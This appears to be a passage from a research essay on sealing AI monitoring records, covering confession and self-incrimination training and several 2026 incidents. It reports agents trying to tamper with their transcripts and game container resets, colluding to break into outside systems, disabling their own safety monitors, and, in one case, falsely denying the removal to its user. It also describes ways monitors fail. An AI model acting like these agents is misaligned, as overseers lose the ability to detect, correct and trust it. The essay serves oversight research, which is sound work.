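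There was less manipulation when gaps were shorter, in both air monitoring and option grants. The two-day reporting rule for option grants is the better evidence for sealing, because it changed only how soon a record became fixed. An estimated 10% of grants were still manipulated under the rule, and the problem was worst among those reported late. If late seals were not penalized, sealing AI monitoring records more often would probably reduce manipulation but shift what remained to delays and outages.

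These studies all concern people and firms with continuing interests. A nursing home expects another inspection next year, and an executive keeps the money from a backdated option. An AI agent may have no such interests, but it may have learned similar habits from human behaviour.

Most of the studies also measure how people behave around a check, which corresponds to an agent choosing when to act rather than when to confess. The option studies concern false dates in a company's own records, so they are more relevant to operators than to agents. Only the Audit Policy involves real confessions, and its records measure delay in days from the date of discovery, which outsiders can seldom observe. None of the studies documents a violator that learned it had been detected and hurried to confess before the authority could prove the violation.

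## AI models and their operators: experiments and incidents

A regulator can only influence the timing of a firm's report of a violation, but a developer can train a model to report at a particular moment. In one method, the model confesses after it finishes its answer. In another, an agent files a report while it is misbehaving. Monitoring records therefore need to be sealed at different times for the two methods.

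### Confessions requested after the answer

OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model to produce confessions. After the model answers the user, it receives a system message (an instruction from whoever runs the model) to report on that answer. In the report, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything that was unclear.

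In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the counts were wrong. When the system message asked for a confession, the model admitted that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI ran the model through tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke instructions, and would be 8.8% if it did so in half the cases and 44% if it did so in a tenth. OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake the model hadn't noticed, so the 4.4% is not a measure of deliberate concealment.

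OpenAI also trained a model using a weak judge that the model could fool. The weak judge's scores for the model's answers rose, while a stronger judge rated the answers as getting worse. The weak judge also scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every violation. OpenAI's explanation is that an honest account is usually easier to produce than a convincing false one. It calls the work a small-scale proof of concept.

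With this method, the operator controls the timing because the model confesses when asked. Suppose the agent in the credential example finishes its task at 10:24 and the operator requests a confession at 10:25. A seal between the two would cover the 10:20 flag, and the agent could not avoid this. But an operator that wanted less evidence could ask at 10:06, before any monitor had looked at the database access. A fixed rule, such as requesting a confession within a minute of every completed task, would remove most of that discretion.

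### Reports made during the act

*Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a method called self-incrimination. The researchers placed agents in 45 simulated environments and instructed them to pursue a hidden task alongside the user's task. They inserted a call to a reporting tool next to each step that served the hidden task, then trained each model on about 400 pairs of these edited runs.

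Three models were tested in 15 new environments, which involved writing code, administering computers and doing office work. The typical test run was about twice as long as the typical training run. The table shows how often an agent completed its hidden task undetected.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% |

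These percentages count attacks that both succeeded and went undetected. If GPT-4.1 still succeeded 56% of the time after training, about one successful attack in nine went unreported. The agents almost never filed a report when they had done nothing wrong.

Training on instructed misbehaviour also reduced the number of undetected attacks in a simulated company where nobody told the agent to misbehave. The agent discovered that an executive wanted to replace it, and it had the chance to blackmail him, leak confidential information or cancel an emergency rescue. An automated search found prompts that weakened the training's effect, and self-reports combined with a monitor held up better than either alone.

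When an agent reports an act while carrying it out, no monitor can have flagged the act before the report. In the credential example, the agent would call the reporting tool at 10:05, as it opened the database, and the monitor would flag the act at 10:20. Sealing the records every second would not put the flag before the report. The operator would need to use the approach described earlier for late flags, sealing the monitor itself and running the review as usual with the reporting call removed from the monitor's copy.

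Lee and colleagues compared agents' self-reports with a GPT-4.1 monitor set to flag 5% of innocent runs. The monitor missed 38% to 46% of the attacks that the agents reported. At those rates, an operator that had promised not to use self-reports would have no independent flag for about four in ten of the reported attacks.

An agent that reliably incriminates itself has little opportunity to choose when to report. Lee and colleagues compare this habit to the pattern-completion that makes jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) hard to prevent. The report follows from the act much as one phrase follows another, without any change in the agent's goals. They contrast self-incrimination with confessions, which directly pressure the model to be honest but need an extra step after the answer.

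| Kind of self-report | Who sets the time | What a seal just before it can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Confession on request | The operator | Any flag raised before the request |
| Report during the act | The developer, through training | Earlier records, but no flag for that act |
| Report the agent volunteers | The agent | Any flag raised before the agent reports |

Neither experiment tested agents that volunteer reports, which have the most freedom to choose when to report. OpenAI's request determined when the model reported, and Lee and colleagues' training tied the timing to the act being reported.

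### Whether a model could time a report

To time a report around a seal, a model would have to know what the operator records and when, keep track of time, and delay the report until the right moment. Incidents in 2026 provide some indirect evidence about each ability.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and from Redwood Research read the agents' transcripts and reasoning for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). At least 20% of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. The agents expected an automated scorer to read the transcripts and check that they had solved their tasks in the intended way.

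OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents also paid little attention to their written reasoning, which a scorer with the full transcript would have seen. They were therefore willing to plan around a record but wrong about who would read it and why. An agent equally wrong about a sealing schedule would gain nothing by timing its report, but it would not have to guess if the operator published the schedule.

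The same agents tried to exploit the timing of their records. Their containers (isolated working environments) sometimes reset, which erased recent activity from the transcript. According to METR, agents put considerable effort into triggering and predicting resets, and failed repeatedly. Of these incidents, this is the closest parallel to a model trying to act in the gap between seals. It suggests that irregular timing can defeat a capable agent that is looking for a pattern, although the agents' difficulty in triggering resets was a separate obstacle.

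Holding back seems easier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes agents that decided to wait for another agent's signal before continuing the attack. One agent had doubts about running unauthorized code and paused, but went ahead when a second agent gave the order with a six-minute deadline.

Models can be badly wrong about the date. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an incident in which the company's Mythos 5 model took the correct year on a computer's clock, 2026, as proof that its surroundings were staged. An agent that is wrong about the year can still measure twenty minutes by reading the clock twice, so an operator should not rely on a model's poor sense of time.

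Whether a model admits to something may depend on who will see the admission as well as when they will see it. When Anthropic later questioned Mythos 5 about the incident, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. Its answers were inconsistent, and this is one model in one investigation. Still, this could be a problem for the intake seal proposed earlier, in which an outside party receives the encrypted report first. That party protects the agent against a dishonest operator, but its presence might make some models less candid.

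A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether agents time their reports to the seal. Researchers could give agents a reporting tool and a known sealing schedule, then show each agent a monitor's flag about something it had done. The next seal would be two steps away for half the agents and eight steps away for the other half. Agents that ignored the schedule would be equally likely to report within two steps in both groups. With 200 agents in each group, if 45% reported within two steps when the seal was close and 30% when it was distant, the difference would be about three standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. Adding a third group that didn't know the schedule would let researchers tell whether the agents were responding to the seal or to something else about the task.

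### What the Hugging Face records could prove

The Hugging Face incident shows how hard it can be to say when an operator knew something. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent left the first message for other agents on an internal package server on May 12. Agents that were supposed to work separately came to use the server as a message board. In late May, an internal team noticed some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. On July 5, the security team opened an incident because the server had failed, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board.

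The agents rebuilt the board on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face's servers on July 11. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on July 19, its investigators linked the two events the next day, and the company disclosed its involvement on July 21.

The detection lag is eight days, measured from the break-in to the alert. But someone at OpenAI had seen an early sign about six weeks before the break-in. If an agent had confessed to the attack on July 15, a sealed note from May could have proved that a team knew of unauthorized messages, but not that anyone knew about Hugging Face.

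OpenAI also says that its current monitors, which read models' reasoning and were not running on these tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is a claim of inevitable discovery, so the monitor's version matters. For its review of past runs, OpenAI used what it had learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, and a monitor improved in August cannot show what the July version would have found.

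The records had weaknesses that regular seals would have reduced. METR worked from about 1,300 transcripts that gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Its investigators had to reconstruct the action times, and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions. They estimate that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents joined the attack. With that much activity, even a small error in the reconstructed times could change whether a message seems to come before or after a flag.

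OpenAI copied the message board on July 20. By then, agents had gained administrator access to the computers that hosted it, so they could have changed or deleted messages. METR thinks this unlikely but could not rule it out. If OpenAI had anchored the board's contents every hour from July 8, investigators could have checked the later copy against the anchors. Anchors would not have helped with the false entries that agents created as they worked, some of which appeared in about 7% of the transcripts. These were mostly small tests, but a seal would have preserved them just as it preserved the genuine entries.

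After the incident, OpenAI set a new rule for its most severe alerts. If responders cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent that learned of the alert could report itself during that half-hour, so the operator should seal the alert before the responders decide.

### Weeks between discovery and disclosure

In an internal test in June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. When it could not get some of the data, the agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the breach to June 18, OpenAI's discovery of it to August 11, and the company's notice to the Australian government to September 10. Documents from the Australian parliament, which use local time, put the first two events a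 day later.

OpenAI did not know about the breach for the first 54 of the 84 days. It found the breach during a review of billions of test and training runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The company attributed the remaining 30 days to "validating and investigating the facts", as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported. The government had not detected the breach either, and Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that its investigation would examine why.

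A copy of the records sealed on August 11 would help test OpenAI's explanation. If the first internal note already identified the portal and the method, and the next month of checking added little, the explanation would look weak. If the note recorded only some suspicious web requests, a month of checking would be easier to defend. Without a sealed copy, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of what it knew.

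The notice also illustrates the earlier rule that a report counts from the moment the recipient could first have read it. OpenAI's email reached a public mailbox for security tips at 2:42 a.m. on Thursday, September 10, Australian time. According to Information Age, nobody noticed it until a routine check at 2:12 p.m. on Friday. If an operator handled incoming reports the same way, a day and a half of new monitor outputs would accumulate while an unsealed report was available to read.

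Anthropic disclosed its incidents much sooner after finding them. OpenAI's announcement on July 21 prompted Anthropic to start reviewing 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs on July 23. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. On July 27 it notified the two affected organisations it could reach, neither of which had noticed the intrusions. It published an account on July 30.

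The quick review missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, and disclosed it in September. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Nothing indicates that Anthropic had known about the January incident and withheld it. The transcripts had existed for about seven months, but the existence of a raw log does not show that anyone had noticed the intrusion.

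Anthropic also changed its interpretation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly. Both assessments appear to have been honest readings of the evidence at the time. If a model had confessed in August, Anthropic, like the analyst in the earlier example, would have had to show that the confession did not cause the change.

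Monitors can make the same mistake as people. Anthropic tested newer monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded them that nothing real was at stake. An operator relying on those monitors would have sealed a record that didn't flag the incident.

| Incident | Act | Developer's discovery | Disclosure |
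|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11 | July 19 | July 21, publicly |
| Medicare portal | June 18 | August 11 | September 10, to the government |
| Anthropic's first three | From April | By July 24 | July 27, to those it could reach |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | September 9, publicly |
| Weakened OpenAI monitoring | October 3 and by October 6 | October 6 for the second | October 20, publicly |

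### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

The two October incidents in the last row are the most relevant to sealing because they affected the monitors themselves. On October 3, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a testing system. Someone had told it not to send messages on the workplace chat service, and it took this as a reason to switch off alerts to the security team. In the second incident, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a monitor while copying code from another project, then told the user it had not.

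Press accounts date the second case differently. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) dates the agent's act to October 6, while The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) dates its discovery to that day. Both could be right, but the time between the act and its discovery could be anything from minutes to days. Someone judging a self-report would need to know when each happened.

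OpenAI has not established that the agents wanted to escape oversight. Both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation and was testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring. The false denial is more troubling than the removal because the agent gave a wrong answer to the person best placed to correct the problem.

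The agent's motive for disabling a monitor makes little difference to sealing. If an agent disables a monitor at 10:04 and uses the credential at 10:05, there will be no flag at 10:20. The agent could then confess whenever it chose, and the raw log would be the operator's only independent check on the confession. Each snapshot should therefore list which monitors were running. If a monitor were listed in the 10:00 snapshot but not in the 10:05 one, the operator would have evidence, sealed before the confession, that it had stopped running.

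The Korea Times reports that OpenAI also found several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. Such cases seem to be new to the public record. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that METR began in early 2026, lists 25 incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions and acted deceptively. In none of them did an agent effectively disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs.

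### Telling a slow report from a strategic one

A long delay alone does not prove that anyone timed a report strategically. An investigator would also have to establish that the operator or agent knew of the misconduct, could have reported it, and waited in order to gain something. The 54 days before OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach do not meet the first condition. In the following 30 days, OpenAI knew of the breach and could have reported it, but its explanation for the delay is plausible and nothing public disproves it.

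The clearest evidence of a decision to withhold comes from another incident, in spring 2026, when OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI officials knew about it and chose not to disclose it, according to Reuters reporting summarized in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published its story. The company later said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

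OpenAI deliberately stayed silent, but not necessarily to gain an advantage from the timing. It may have applied a narrow definition in good faith or wanted to avoid the publicity. Nothing in these reports suggests that it was waiting for a particular date or trying to get ahead of someone else's evidence. The case does show that an operator can know about misconduct for weeks without outsiders being able to prove that it knew, and a sealed record would make such proof possible.

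None of these incidents is known to have been discovered because an agent reported itself. A security alert revealed the Hugging Face attack, and reviews of old transcripts revealed the Medicare breach and Anthropic's four incidents. The incidents therefore provide evidence about how operators handle delay and how agents treat monitoring, but almost none about when an agent would report itself.

OpenAI has since set targets for how quickly it discloses incidents. Its September 2026 disclosure process, set out in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, sorts incidents by how much investigation they need. The company aims to publish the simplest within six business days and those needing minor investigation within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The October 20 disclosure came about twelve business days after the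 first monitoring incident and ten after the second was found.

OpenAI's framework sets no fixed timetable for complex cases, a category that OpenAI said would have included the Hugging Face incident, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The framework therefore allows unlimited delay for the incidents that matter most to outsiders. An operator may have good reason to take longer over these, such as protecting a victim whose system is still vulnerable. But it could seal its first findings on the day it made them and publish them later, so that outsiders could still check what it knew at the start, however long the investigation took.

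### Legal deadlines

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline, but it doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027.

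The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for a first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI signed the code, but the wiki incident does not fit its categories cleanly, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out.

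OpenAI took 30 days in the case of the Medicare breach, longer than any of these limits, but it did not necessarily break a law. California's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and the portal held aggregate statistics. The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI did not class the October incidents among its most severe, so they may not meet that condition either.

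All these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, not when it happens. A developer that reviews its transcripts once a year could comply while leaving a breach undiscovered for months. It could also dispute when it learned of the incident, for example by saying that an early flag was too vague to count. Sealed monitor outputs would let a regulator confirm that each flag existed by a certain date, and sealed access records would show who had opened it.

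A protected self-report could also start the 24-hour deadline for notifying the regulator. An operator that first learns of a reportable incident from an agent's confession must still tell the regulator, whatever it promised the agent. It can seal its records before opening the report and still meet the deadline, because an intake seal takes seconds and the suggested wait during an outage is five minutes.
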